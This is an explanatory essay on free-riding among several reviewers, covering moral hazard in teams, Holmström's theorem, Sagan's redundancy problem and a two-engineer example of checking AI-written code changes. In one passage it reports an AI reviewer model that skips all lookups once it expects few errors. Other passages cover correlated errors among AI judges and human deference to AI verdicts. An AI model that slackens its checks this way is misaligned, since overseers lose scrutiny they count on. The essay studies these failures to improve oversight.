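# Free-riding among several monitors: moral hazard in teams and when a second reviewer reduces scrutiny

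## Why two reviewers may not be twice as careful as one

Free-riding among monitors occurs when people who check the same work, and share the consequences of a mistake, check less carefully because others are checking too. Economists study it as part of the theory of moral hazard in teams, and psychologists and safety engineers have each studied it separately. The problem can arise wherever an organisation responds to an error by adding another checker, as do auditors, hospitals, banks, nuclear power stations and companies that let AI systems make or prepare decisions.

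Suppose a software company uses an AI assistant to write changes to the program that runs an online shop, and no change goes live until two engineers, Ruth and Omar, have both approved it. Companies tend to adopt such rules after something has gone wrong. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. Internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised describe a 90-day "code safety reset" across 335 critical systems, with two reviews before any change went live. Amazon disputes part of this account. It said that only one incident involved AI tools (an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki), and it denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use such tools. The episode is therefore better evidence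 that companies are inclined to add reviewers after failures than that they have a settled rule about AI.

### The arithmetic, and what it takes for granted

Suppose Ruth, working alone, catches 80 per cent of the errors in the AI's changes. Her miss rate, the probability that a reviewer lets an existing error pass, is 20 per cent. Omar is equally good. If his misses are independent of hers, both miss an error 20 per cent of 20 per cent of the time, or 4 per cent. This is the all-miss probability, the probability that every reviewer lets an existing error pass. The pair therefore catches 96 per cent of errors, and a third equally good, independent reviewer would raise that to 99.2 per cent.

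Engineers have relied on this multiplication for decades. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Regulators also liked that it gave them very low failure probabilities without the tests needed to establish them directly. If two independent parts each fail with probability 1 in 10,000, they fail together with probability 1 in 100 million.

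The calculation is right only if the misses are independent and Ruth still catches 80 per cent once Omar has joined her. A spare capacitor meets the second condition automatically, but Ruth may not, and a moderate drop would be enough to cancel the benefit of adding Omar. If both engineers drop from 80 to 55 per cent, the pair catches slightly less than Ruth used to catch alone.

Some evidence from an AI model suggests that a checker's effort depends on how many errors it expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which one Claude model checked briefs drafted by another, with nine lookups enough to cover every line. The reviewer checked more when it was told of a higher error rate, and 96 per cent of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. The switch came somewhere between an error rate of 2 and 5 per cent. Suppose two reviewers work in sequence and the second has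 a threshold in that range. If 6 per cent of drafts are wrong and the first reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, just over 1 per cent of the drafts that pass are still wrong. The second reviewer would then check nothing, although it would have checked everything if it were working alone. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who have colleagues, habits and reputations, but it does make a fixed catch rate of 80 per cent seem a strange assumption.

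### What each reviewer stands to gain

In economics, the company is the principal, which wants the work done and sets the pay, and Ruth and Omar are its agents, who do the work. The company wants their attention but cannot see it, since an approval after half an hour of reading looks the same as one after ten seconds. This is the problem of moral hazard, in which the principal cannot observe an agent's effort and so cannot pay for it directly. Holmstrom (2018) warns in his Nobel lecture against taking the word "effort" literally, and for a reviewer it should cover more than time spent reading. It also includes looking up a doubtful fact and raising an objection that annoys a colleague.

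The company can at least see whether the shop breaks. Say that it docks both engineers $1,000 whenever an error goes live, and that one change in ten contains an error. A careful read catches 80 per cent of errors and costs the reader $40 worth of trouble. Approving a change unread costs nothing and catches nothing. (These figures are invented to keep the sums easy.)

When Ruth works alone, reading a change saves her on average 0.1 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $80, so she reads it. Suppose Omar joins and reads every change. Errors get past him in only two changes out of a hundred, so Ruth's own reading now saves her 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16. That is too little to justify the effort, and she stops, though her character hasn't changed and she has judged the odds correctly. Omar's work protects her pay as well as his, and lowering one's own effort for that reason is called free-riding.

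Economists predict what the two will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. In one equilibrium, Omar reads everything and Ruth approves without reading. In another, they swap roles. A third is symmetric, meaning that identical people behave identically. Each engineer picks changes at random and reads 62.5 per cent of them, which catches half of all errors. A careful read by the other engineer then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40, exactly what it costs, so neither gains by reading more or less.

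| Arrangement | Careful reads per change | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 1 | 80% |
| Both always read (the hopeful arithmetic) | 2 | 96% |
| One reads, the other approves unread | 1 | 80% |
| Each reads 62.5% of changes at random | 1.25 | 75% |

In the last row, the company gets a quarter more careful reading than it got from Ruth alone, yet more errors reach its customers. This happens because neither engineer knows which changes the other has read. They both read the same 39 per cent of the changes, where the second reading adds little, and leave 14 per cent unread.

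"Total scrutiny" can therefore mean either the sum of all reviewers' effort or the chance that somebody catches an error. In the last row, a manager who counts hours will see an improvement even though the shop breaks more often. The number of reviewers is an even worse measure. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review. In the model, better generative AI makes it more attractive to accept a review and not do the work. Past a certain level of AI capability, people who used to decline now accept and shirk, so the pool of reviewers grows while average effort falls.

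The bad outcome is not inevitable. If a careful read cost each engineer $10 in effort instead of $40, the remaining $16 benefit would be enough to justify it, both engineers would read everything, and the company would get its 96 per cent detection rate. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, lets reviewers choose any level of care and finds that each reviewer's miss rate rises as the team grows, while the effect on the probability that they all miss an error depends on how the cost of checking rises with the level of care.

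Ruth's and Omar's efforts are strategic substitutes, which means that one person's effort is worth less when the other works. This is because the approval rule lets a single objection stop a change. If the company instead blocked a change only when both engineers objected, Ruth's reading would be worth nothing if Omar approved unread, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $64 if he read. Their efforts would then be strategic complements, which means that one person's effort is worth more when the other works, so Omar's diligence would give Ruth a reason to read. But two careful readers would stop only 64 per cent of errors, because both would have to spot the same one.

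### Other ways for a second reviewer to add little

Free-riding is a response to incentives, so the right change in incentives ought to reduce it. A second reviewer can also add less scrutiny than expected for reasons that changes in pay would not affect.

Omar may simply feel less responsible when Ruth's name is on the form too. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put in less effort in a group than alone, whatever the cause, so free-riding is one form of it. Loafing that involves no calculation poses a different problem for the company, because it could persist even when careful reading is well worth Omar's effort. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects a similar effect behind the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. Norman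 concludes that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching the fault, but the case isn't strong enough evidence for that, because if all the reviewers had worked from the same wrong drawing, they would have missed the fault however hard they looked.

That alternative is a shared blind spot, which violates the other condition behind the 96 per cent figure. Suppose one error in ten is of a kind neither Ruth nor Omar would ever recognise, and each catches eight out of nine of the rest. Each still catches 80 per cent of all errors, but together they catch only 89 per cent, even though both are working as hard as they can. Downer recounts how the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in 1996. Its guidance computer failed on a number too large for it to handle and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

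AI reviewers make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A human checking an AI probably shares fewer of its mistakes, but still shares some. In screening mammography, for example, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

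A second reviewer who makes the effort may still defer to the first. Omar reads the change properly and doubts one line, but he sees that Ruth has approved it and lets the matter go, so his verdict adds nothing to hers. When an AI gives its verdict first, both engineers see it and can defer to it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers who receive AI suggestions may adopt them in place of their own judgement, and cites work on data annotation and coding in which AI output measurably shifted what people produced. It says user studies are still needed to find out how often this makes people pass on the AI's errors in peer review.

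These cases look alike from the outside, since in each one an error went live after two people approved it, but they need very different remedies. Hiding Ruth's verdict until Omar has given his own would help against deference, but not against free-riding, because Omar would still know that Ruth was reading. A larger fine would do nothing about an error that neither of them can recognise.

### Where the question came from

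After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One danger was a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once, such as a guard who works for the attackers. Another was overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan saw overcompensation in the 1986 Challenger disaster. Managers at the contractor dropped their support for postponing the launch after an official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold had weakened both rings.

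The danger closest to Ruth and Omar's situation is what Sagan called social shirking. Spare parts in a machine are usually "unaware of each other's existence", but guards know that other guards are on duty. Sagan illustrated this with a model in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards fail independently, two together are 84 per cent effective, four are 76 per cent effective, and six are 0 per cent effective.

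Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that those numbers were assumptions. If each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks above 90 per cent and never collapses, and no public data existed to show which curve was right. Bunn also found a reason the effect could run the other way. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but with enough colleagues beside them they might stand and fight. In *How a System Backfires*, a later simulation of Sagan's argument, Ghaffarzadegan found that infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew, while shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Sagan's case is therefore a good reason to ask how people respond to a colleague, but it doesn't reliably show how large the response is. Sagan himself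 did not recommend against hiring more guards.

Economists had come to the problem three decades earlier. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), considered two men who lift cargo into a truck together. The total load doesn't show how much each man contributed, so each has a reason to slack, and it makes sense to appoint someone to watch them. To keep the monitor from slacking too, they proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, so that a careless monitor bears the whole loss. This works for one monitor, but if Ruth and Omar share the job, they have to split what is left, and each bears only part of the loss from a careless approval. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule for dividing the whole remainder between them fully restores the incentive to be careful.

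## A partnership that divides what it produces: Holmström's theorem

Holmström modelled a partnership of n members, with n at least two, in which everyone can see what the group produces but not who did the work. Member i chooses an effort level aᵢ, and the members' efforts together produce an output worth x. More effort from anyone raises x, though with diminishing returns. Effort costs member i vᵢ(aᵢ), and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Output doesn't depend on chance, so if it is lower than it should be, somebody has slacked.

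Since the partners can see only x, their pay can depend only on x. A sharing rule gives member i an amount sᵢ(x), which leaves that member with sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ) after the cost of effort. A share can be negative, meaning the member pays a fine. The only restriction is budget balance, which requires the shares to add up to x for every x, so the partners neither give any of x to outsiders nor throw any away.

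Efforts are efficient if they maximize total surplus, which is output minus everyone's effort costs. The theorem is that if efficiency requires some work from every member, no balanced sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. Under any such rule, at least one partner gains by doing a little less than the efficient amount while the others do their part.

### The proof

At the efficient level, a member's last unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs. A member will supply that unit only if they receive all of the added output, since someone who keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar will stop sooner. So every member's share has to rise by a full dollar when output rises by a dollar, or sᵢ′(x) = 1 for each i. But under budget balance the shares together rise by one dollar, so their slopes sum to 1. With two or more members, these conditions cannot both hold.

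Border, whose 2004 lecture notes fill gaps in Holmström's own proof, labels this a "fake proof". It covers only smooth rules, where each share has a slope. The partners could instead write a rule with a cliff in it, so that a member loses all pay if output is one cent short. A cliff has no slope, and it can make even a tiny lapse very expensive. The general argument has to rule out cliffs too, and it goes like this:

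1. Suppose some balanced rule does make the efficient efforts an equilibrium, with output x*. Pick a small shortfall, ε.
2. For each member, find the cut in effort that would lower output by exactly ε if everyone else kept working. The cut saves that member some effort. To deter it, the member's pay must fall by at least the amount saved when output drops from x* to x* − ε.
3. The partners see the same output, x* − ε, whoever made the cut. They cannot single out the culprit, so everyone's pay has to fall, each by enough to deter that person. Total pay must therefore fall by at least the sum of all n savings.
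4. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε.
5. At the efficient level the last bit of effort costs what it produces, so for a small ε each saving is almost exactly ε, and the n savings sum to almost nε. That is more than ε, which contradicts step 4.

Cutting pay sharply when output falls below x* doesn't help, because the members must still divide everything they produce. If one member's pay drops sharply, another's must jump, and that other member would gain by causing the shortfall.

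### How much the partners lose

Suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts, and effort a costs a member a²/2. The marginal unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs a, so each member should work until a = 1, and n members should produce n. With equal shares, a member receives 1/n of each extra unit of output and stops at a = 1/n. Total output is then n × 1/n = 1, however many members there are.

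| Members | Effort of each | Total effort | Surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5.00 |

Ten partners together produce no more than one person working alone. Their surplus is higher only because ten small efforts are less tiring than one large one. Unequal percentages don't raise the total either, since two partners with a 70–30 split work 0.7 and 0.3, which still adds up to 1. Iwata argues in *Team production and constant share* that fixed percentages do as well as any other balanced rule, which is true in this example as long as every member does some work.

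These partners free-ride for a different reason than Ruth and Omar do. When output is a sum, one partner's effort adds just as much whether or not the others work, and each slacks only because the reward is split. Reviewers can have both problems at once. Suppose the figures are the same as before, but each error that goes live does $3,000 of damage and the company makes its reviewers pay for all of it. Working alone, Ruth saves 0.1 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $240 by reading a change. If Omar reads too and they split the damage evenly, she saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,500 = $24. Omar's catches reduce her saving by a factor of five, and splitting the damage halves what is left.

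The second read is still worth having, since it prevents $48 of damage for $40 of effort. But to make both engineers read, the company would have to charge each of them at least $2,500 per error, or $5,000 in all, and there is only $3,000 of damage to divide. If each error cost $5,000 or more, an even split would be enough to make both read. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that people can reduce their effort a little at a time, whereas Ruth and Omar either read a change or don't.

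A fixed bonus pool is worse, because the company pays out the same total every year however many errors get past the reviewers. With an even split, neither engineer loses anything when an error goes live. With any other split based only on the joint result, whatever Ruth loses after an error goes to Omar, who then has a reason to let errors through.

### Letting an outsider keep the money

Holmström's solution was to drop budget balance. Each member receives a bonus if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short by any amount. Each bonus must exceed the cost of that member's efficient effort, and the bonuses together must not exceed the efficient output. In the two-member example, efficient output is 2 and efficient effort costs each member 0.5. If each is offered a bonus of 0.9, a member who expects the other to work gains 0.4 by working and nothing by slacking, so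 both work without anyone having to monitor them.

The partners can't run this scheme alone. If output came to 1.9, they would all prefer to ignore the agreement and share the 1.9, and since they know this in advance, the threat of forfeiture deters nobody. They need a budget breaker, an outsider who keeps what the team forfeits and so has a reason to enforce the contract. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships. Alchian and Demsetz had also wanted an outsider to collect what was left over, but as a reward for watching the workers, which Holmström's outsider doesn't have to do.

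However, this outsider does best when the team fails, as Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. In the example, the outsider gets 0.2 if the team succeeds and 1.9 if it just misses. The outsider can therefore secretly offer one member 1.0 to ease off slightly and still end up with 0.9. The bribed member does better than by working honestly, and the other member has worked for nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason firms spend so much on supervision when a budget-breaking contract would be cheaper.

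The same thing could happen to Ruth and Omar. If the company charges each of them the full $3,000 for every error that goes live, both have good reason to read, but the company loses $3,000 and collects $6,000. It would then profit from buying a worse AI model, even if nobody bribed anyone.

Uno (鵜野, 2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The Failure of Hierarchy"), reviews economists' debate over how serious the objection is. Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that workers who can see the output would know they had been cheated and could dismiss the outsider, or could remove the temptation by paying the outsider a fixed fee. Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller answered in 1992 that workers in most firms cannot dismiss their bosses, and that those who can would also use that power to take back the forfeited money. A fixed fee gives the outsider no reason to do the job well, and giving the forfeited money to a charity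 gives the charity the same interest in failure.

Hammond and Miller also doubted that workers can always tell whether they have met the target. Their example was a bonus plan that the chemical company Du Pont introduced in its fibres division in 1988. The plan paid no bonus if profits were 80 per cent of target or less. A union representative asked how workers were supposed to check the figure when management had so much freedom in calculating it. Reviewers would have the same worry if the company alone decided which incidents were their fault.

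Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, show how the outsider could still work in theory. They add a clause that lets the outsider secretly report any bribe to a judge, who then punishes the member who took it. Members refuse the bribe because they cannot trust the outsider to keep quiet. The scheme depends on an honest judge, and on the secret deal being no easier to enforce than the original contract. Baliga and Sjöström agree with the critics that the budget breaker is useless without such a clause.

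### When the penalty falls on people who worked

Even with an honest outsider, the all-or-nothing bonus has other equilibria. If one of the two partners does nothing, the other would have to produce all 2 units alone, at a cost of 2, to earn a bonus of 0.9. So if each expects the other to be idle, both are idle. The work can also be split unequally. If one partner produces only 0.7, the other will produce the remaining 1.3, because that costs 0.845, which is less than the bonus. Economists have run laboratory tests of group contracts to find out which equilibrium real groups settle into. One proposed way to remove the equilibrium in which everyone slacks is to give identical people unequal bonuses.

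Noise is a more serious problem for reviewers. Holmström's bonus scheme works only if a shortfall proves that someone slacked, but careful reviewers miss things too. Suppose Ruth and Omar lose a joint bonus if any error gets through in a batch of 100 changes. Even when both read everything, they miss an error in 0.4 per cent of changes, so they lose the bonus in about a third of batches. Once an early error has gone live, the bonus also gives them no reason to read the rest of the batch. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes the same weakness in sales bonuses, where a salesperson who can no longer reach this month's target, or has already passed it, will try to push sales into the next month.

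The economist James Mirrlees showed that, in theory, a principal can still get people to work hard when output is noisy. If the noise follows a bell curve, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort. The principal can then punish only such results, but so harshly that people work hard even though they almost never suffer the penalty. Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic, and people's limited wealth is one obvious reason. An engineer cannot pay a $10 million fine, even if it is rarely imposed. For partnerships with noisy output, Legros and Matsushima (1991) found that efficiency depends on how much the members can lose on average, so one rich partner can make up for several poor ones.

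### Keeping the money inside the team

Several economists have tried to do without an outsider who profits from failure, because the arrangement is awkward. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that Holmström's theorem assumes people care only about their average pay. Most people dislike risk, so the team can use a lottery to punish everyone without giving any money away.

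Suppose three partners should produce 3 but produce only 2.9, and each can afford a fine of 10. Under Rasmusen's "scapegoat" contract, one partner chosen at random pays 10, and the other two share 12.9. Under his "massacre" contract, two partners chosen at random pay 10 each, and the third receives 22.9. Both contracts balance the budget and give each partner 0.97 on average. But if the partners dislike risk enough, or the fines are large enough, the prospect of the lottery keeps them all working. The massacre is the riskiest lottery the team can hold, so Rasmusen could prove that it works whenever any balanced contract does. With only two partners, the two contracts are the same.

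No outsider profits here, but the partners still have to hold the lottery quickly, because all of them would rather cancel it before the draw, and only afterwards will the winner object. Rasmusen also acknowledged his model's main weakness, which is that it contains no noise. If a hard-working team sometimes falls short by bad luck, the massacre contract will ruin most of its members by accident, and the milder contract may well be better. This weakness seems decisive for reviewers, who will miss some errors however carefully they read.

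Legros and Matthews (1993) questioned how much the theorem rules out. They found the exact condition under which a balanced rule can achieve full efficiency, and Nolan Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, explains it in terms of temptation. For any output below the efficient level, each member would save some effort by being the one who lowered output to that level. Efficiency is possible if these savings, added across all members, never exceed the output lost. The condition fails when members can make tiny cuts in effort, for the reason in step 5 of the proof. It often holds when they have only a few options, and it holds when each contribution is useless without the others, because then one small lapse wastes everybody's work.

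Where full efficiency is impossible, the partners can often get close. A crude way is to keep one member permanently idle. In the ten-member example, nine could work efficiently for an all-or-nothing bonus while the tenth collected any bonuses they forfeited. This balances the budget within the team and produces a surplus of 4.5, compared with 0.95 from equal shares. Legros and Matthews showed that the tenth member doesn't have to be permanently idle and can work nearly all of the time.

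Suppose there are two partners, A and B. B always works the efficient amount, 1. A also works 1, but secretly does nothing 1 per cent of the time. When output is between 1 and 2, A's pay rises with output by exactly the cost of the extra effort, so A is equally well off at any level of effort. B's work alone should produce 1, so output below 1 proves that B slacked, and B pays A a large fine. B never knows when A is idle, so B has a 1 per cent chance of being caught each time B slacks.

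The surplus is 0.995, compared with 0.75 under equal shares and 1 at best. But B's most tempting lapse would gain it about 0.25, so a 1 per cent risk of exposure deters B only if it stands to lose about 25, when the pair's whole output is 2. If B can lose only 2.6, A has to be idle 10 per cent of the time and the surplus falls to 0.95. Legros and Matthews had therefore shown that a balanced budget doesn't prevent a nearly efficient result if people can bear heavy penalties, which most employees can't. They used a deliberate lapse as a test, and David Rahman later built a contract for monitors around a similar idea.

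Miller's own model needs neither huge fines nor an outsider, provided there are at least three partners and one can see what another does. If the observer reports a colleague for slacking, the colleague's share goes to a partner the observer wasn't watching. The observer's own pay is set so that they never gain from a false report. With two partners the scheme fails, because only the partner who made the report can receive the fine. So Ruth can't police Omar if she collects whatever he forfeits. Secret payments between partners can also undermine the scheme.

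### Paying on what each reviewer found

Step 3 of the proof depends on the partners being unable to tell who slacked. Any evidence about individual effort weakens that step, and Holmström's other main result concerns which evidence is worth using. Holmström proved this result for one agent in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) and extended it to several in the 1982 article.

Suppose an agent's pay already depends on a result, x, and the principal could also make it depend on a second measure, y. The second measure is informative if, among cases with the same x, the probabilities of different values of y still depend on how hard the agent worked. Holmström proved that a contract using y can make both principal and agent better off if and only if y is informative. This holds however noisy y is, as long as it costs nothing to collect, because the principal can make pay depend on y only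 slightly. When that dependence is small enough, the harm from extra risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives.

The result excludes basing a penalty on the size of a loss when the size gives no evidence about someone's care beyond the fact that the loss happened. Suppose locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglar takes. An insurance customer should then pay a fixed amount towards any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't fine Ruth more because an error went live on the busiest shopping day of the year, unless she could have known the change was especially risky and read it more carefully.

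The company can better tell who read carefully if each engineer logs the errors they found before seeing the other's log. In 100 changes with ten errors, a careful reader finds eight on average, while someone who approves everything unread finds none. If Omar catches an error that Ruth missed, the joint result looks fine, but the logs show who found it, so the company can reward Omar without rewarding Ruth. A payment of $500 for each genuine error found would, on average, cover the $40 cost of a careful read, since 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 = $40. If the company pays Ruth even for errors that Omar also found, his work no longer gives her a reason to stop reading carefully.

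Omar's log also helps in judging Ruth's. If she found nothing and he found nine errors, she probably wasn't reading, but if he found nothing either, the changes may have been clean. Holmström concluded that competition among agents is useful only because comparing them reveals information. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that even a noisy ranking of members' efforts can be enough to solve the free-rider problem, with no measure of how much harder one member worked than another.

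Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about individual pay. Their principal doesn't know everything the agents could do, and wants a contract that performs tolerably in the worst case. If the best performer wins a prize, for instance, two agents may each find a way to take credit for the other's work without effort, and end up producing nothing. Dai and Toikka prove that the safest contracts make everyone's pay rise and fall together, even when the principal has good measures of individual performance. Simple profit-sharing, which Holmström showed to be inefficient, is then the best rule for a team that must divide everything it produces.

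The disagreement is mainly about how well the company knows what its reviewers might do. Ruth doesn't lose her $500 when Omar finds an error, so she has no reason to sabotage him, but she has no reason to help him either. She might also report trivial faults as errors or spend her time on the kinds of error that are easiest to find. Holmström himself warns that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from everything else. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. A company that can't reliably tell a serious finding from a trivial one should therefore keep the payment small.

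The company can still keep the log. Holmström's 1979 article notes that a measure remains informative if the principal consults it only after a bad result or only at random, which costs much less than checking every time. The company could collect both engineers' findings on every change but examine them only when an error has gone live and for a small random sample of the rest.

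## Several guards, any one of whom can catch the error

Suppose the company keeps no log and goes back to fining each engineer $1,000 whenever an error goes live. Each engineer pays the full fine but can still free-ride on the other's review. How much damage this does depends on how much extra effort it takes a reviewer to be a little more careful.

### A check that is all or nothing

In the simplest case, a reviewer either reads a change and catches any error in it, or skips it. One reader is enough to protect the whole team, unlike in jobs that depend on everyone's combined effort or on the least careful person. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed games like this one, in which everybody benefits if at least one person volunteers for a task each would rather leave to someone else. Diekmann noted that nobody has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the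 others do, because Ruth should read the change only if Omar won't.

Say that reading a change costs $20 worth of trouble. One change in ten contains an error, so a change that nobody reads costs each engineer an average of $100 in fines. Let K be the cost of checking divided by this expected loss, which here is 0.2. (If K were above 1, even a lone reviewer wouldn't bother.) In a symmetric equilibrium with several reviewers, they can't all read everything, because each would then gain by skipping. They can't all skip everything either, because each would then gain by reading. So they must read some changes at random, and four steps show how many:

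1. Let q be the probability that any one reviewer skips a change. All of Ruth's n − 1 colleagues skip it with probability qⁿ⁻¹.
2. Reading saves Ruth money only when all of them skip, so on average it saves her qⁿ⁻¹ × $100.
3. If that were more than $20 she would read everything, and if it were less she would read nothing. She is willing to read only some changes if the two are equal, which means that qⁿ⁻¹ = K, or q = K^(1/(n−1)).
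4. All n reviewers skip the change with probability qⁿ = K^(n/(n−1)).

| Reviewers | Chance that each one reads a change | Average reads per change | Chance that nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.66 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13.4% |

Five reviewers do about two-thirds more reading than Ruth did alone, yet more than 13 per cent of changes go out unread. This follows from step 3. Ruth reads only if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that all her colleagues have skipped the change, and in equilibrium that chance stays at 20 per cent however many colleagues she has. A change goes out unread if Ruth skips it too. She reads less as the team grows, so the chance that nobody reads a change rises towards 20 per cent.

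The reviewers don't benefit from the extra colleagues either. Each is indifferent between reading and skipping, so for every change, each expects to lose $20 in effort and fines, the same as if they always read it. Five reviewers together lose $100 per change and do a worse job than Ruth did for $20. Diekmann also noted how little the players earn in this equilibrium.

### Choosing how carefully to read

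Most reviewers can also skim, or read closely but not look anything up. Cheng allows for this by letting each reviewer choose any miss rate p between 0 and 1. A lower miss rate takes more effort, and each further reduction takes more than the one before. Let L be the expected fine on a change that nobody checks, and let m(p) be the marginal cost of care, which is what it costs a reviewer to lower the miss rate slightly below p.

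Ruth becomes more careful until the last bit of care costs as much as it saves. It saves her money only when all her colleagues miss the error, which they do with probability pⁿ⁻¹ if everyone behaves alike. So in the symmetric equilibrium

m(p) = L × pⁿ⁻¹.

When another reviewer joins, the right-hand side shrinks, which is why miss rates in Cheng's model rise with the size of the team, whatever the cost curve looks like. To find out what happens to the team, multiply both sides by p:

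p × m(p) = L × pⁿ.

The right-hand side is now the all-miss probability multiplied by a constant. Since p rises when a reviewer joins, the all-miss probability falls only if m(p) falls by a larger percentage than p rises. The percentage by which m(p) falls when p rises by 1 per cent is the elasticity of marginal cost with respect to the miss rate, and Cheng's condition is that it must exceed 1. If it does, slackening a little relieves Ruth of a lot of strain, so she slackens only a little before care is worthwhile again.

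The effect is easiest to see with cost curves that have the same elasticity, s, at every miss rate. Let m(p) = K × L × p^(−s), where K is now the cost of the first bit of care relative to the loss. Each reviewer's miss rate is then K^(1/(n−1+s)), and the all-miss probability is K^(n/(n−1+s)). The table compares three illustrative curves of this kind, which are not taken from Cheng. For each curve, K is set so that a lone reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors.

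| Elasticity s | Cost of halving the miss rate again | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 30% less than the last halving | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | The same as the last halving | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Twice as much as the last halving | 10% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

If each reviewer's miss rate stayed at 10 per cent as reviewers were added, 1 per cent of errors would get past two independent reviewers and 0.1 per cent would get past three. None of the curves comes close to these rates.

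An elasticity of 1 describes a reviewer who rereads a change several times and catches half of the remaining errors on each pass. Ruth and Omar together then make the same number of passes as Ruth used to make alone, so the company gets no benefit from hiring Omar.

With an elasticity of 2, obvious errors take little effort to find and obscure ones take a great deal. Two moderately careful reviewers therefore catch more errors than one very careful reviewer, with less total effort. If L is $100, Ruth alone spends $9 worth of effort per change, whereas the pair spends a total of $7.28 and misses less than half as many errors.

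An elasticity of 0.5 resembles a job in which most of the work goes into understanding the change, after which looking for more errors takes little extra effort. Two people who each do such a job incompletely waste effort. Each of them misses 46 per cent of errors, and together they let through more than twice as many as Ruth did alone.

The volunteer's dilemma is the case where s = 0. Each percentage point cut from the miss rate then takes the same effort, whether the rate is falling from 100 per cent or from 10. This is true, for example, of a reviewer who reads a random share of the changes and catches every error in them. The probability that every reviewer misses the error is again K^(n/(n−1)).

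Cheng assumes that perfect detection has infinite cost, which is true of the curves with s = 1 and s = 2 but not of those with s below 1. At s = 0.5, catching every error costs only about 46 per cent more than catching nine in ten. The assumption rules out an elasticity that stays well below 1 down to a miss rate of zero. It still allows an elasticity below 1 at miss rates of 10 or 30 per cent, which are more realistic, so an extra reviewer can do harm in Cheng's model too. Cheng gives no data on which curve real reviewers face.

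Every reviewer in these examples pays the full fine. If the company instead divides a single penalty among them, as it would under budget balance, each reviewer's incentive to be careful shrinks again. With s = 1, dividing the penalty equally raises the all-miss probability from 10 per cent for one reviewer to 20 per cent for two and 30 per cent for three. With s = 2, two reviewers still do better than one, but their all-miss probability is 7.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent when each pays the full fine, and it rises beyond three reviewers.

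### Putting one person in charge

So far, nobody has known whose job it is to read a particular change. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) explains that the volunteer's dilemma also has n equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers, like those in which either Ruth or Omar does all the reading. Every change is then read before it goes out, and the team spends only $20 on each. The reviewers may not reach one of these equilibria by themselves, since each would prefer somebody else to do the work, but the company can select one by naming Ruth as the responsible reviewer.

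Naming Ruth also undoes the harm when s = 0.5. If Omar does nothing, her best choice is the 10 per cent miss rate she had when she worked alone. Omar's care would then matter only for the one error in ten that she misses, so the first bit of it would save him 10 per cent of L but cost him 32 per cent of L. He therefore does nothing, and together they miss 10 per cent of errors instead of 22 per cent.

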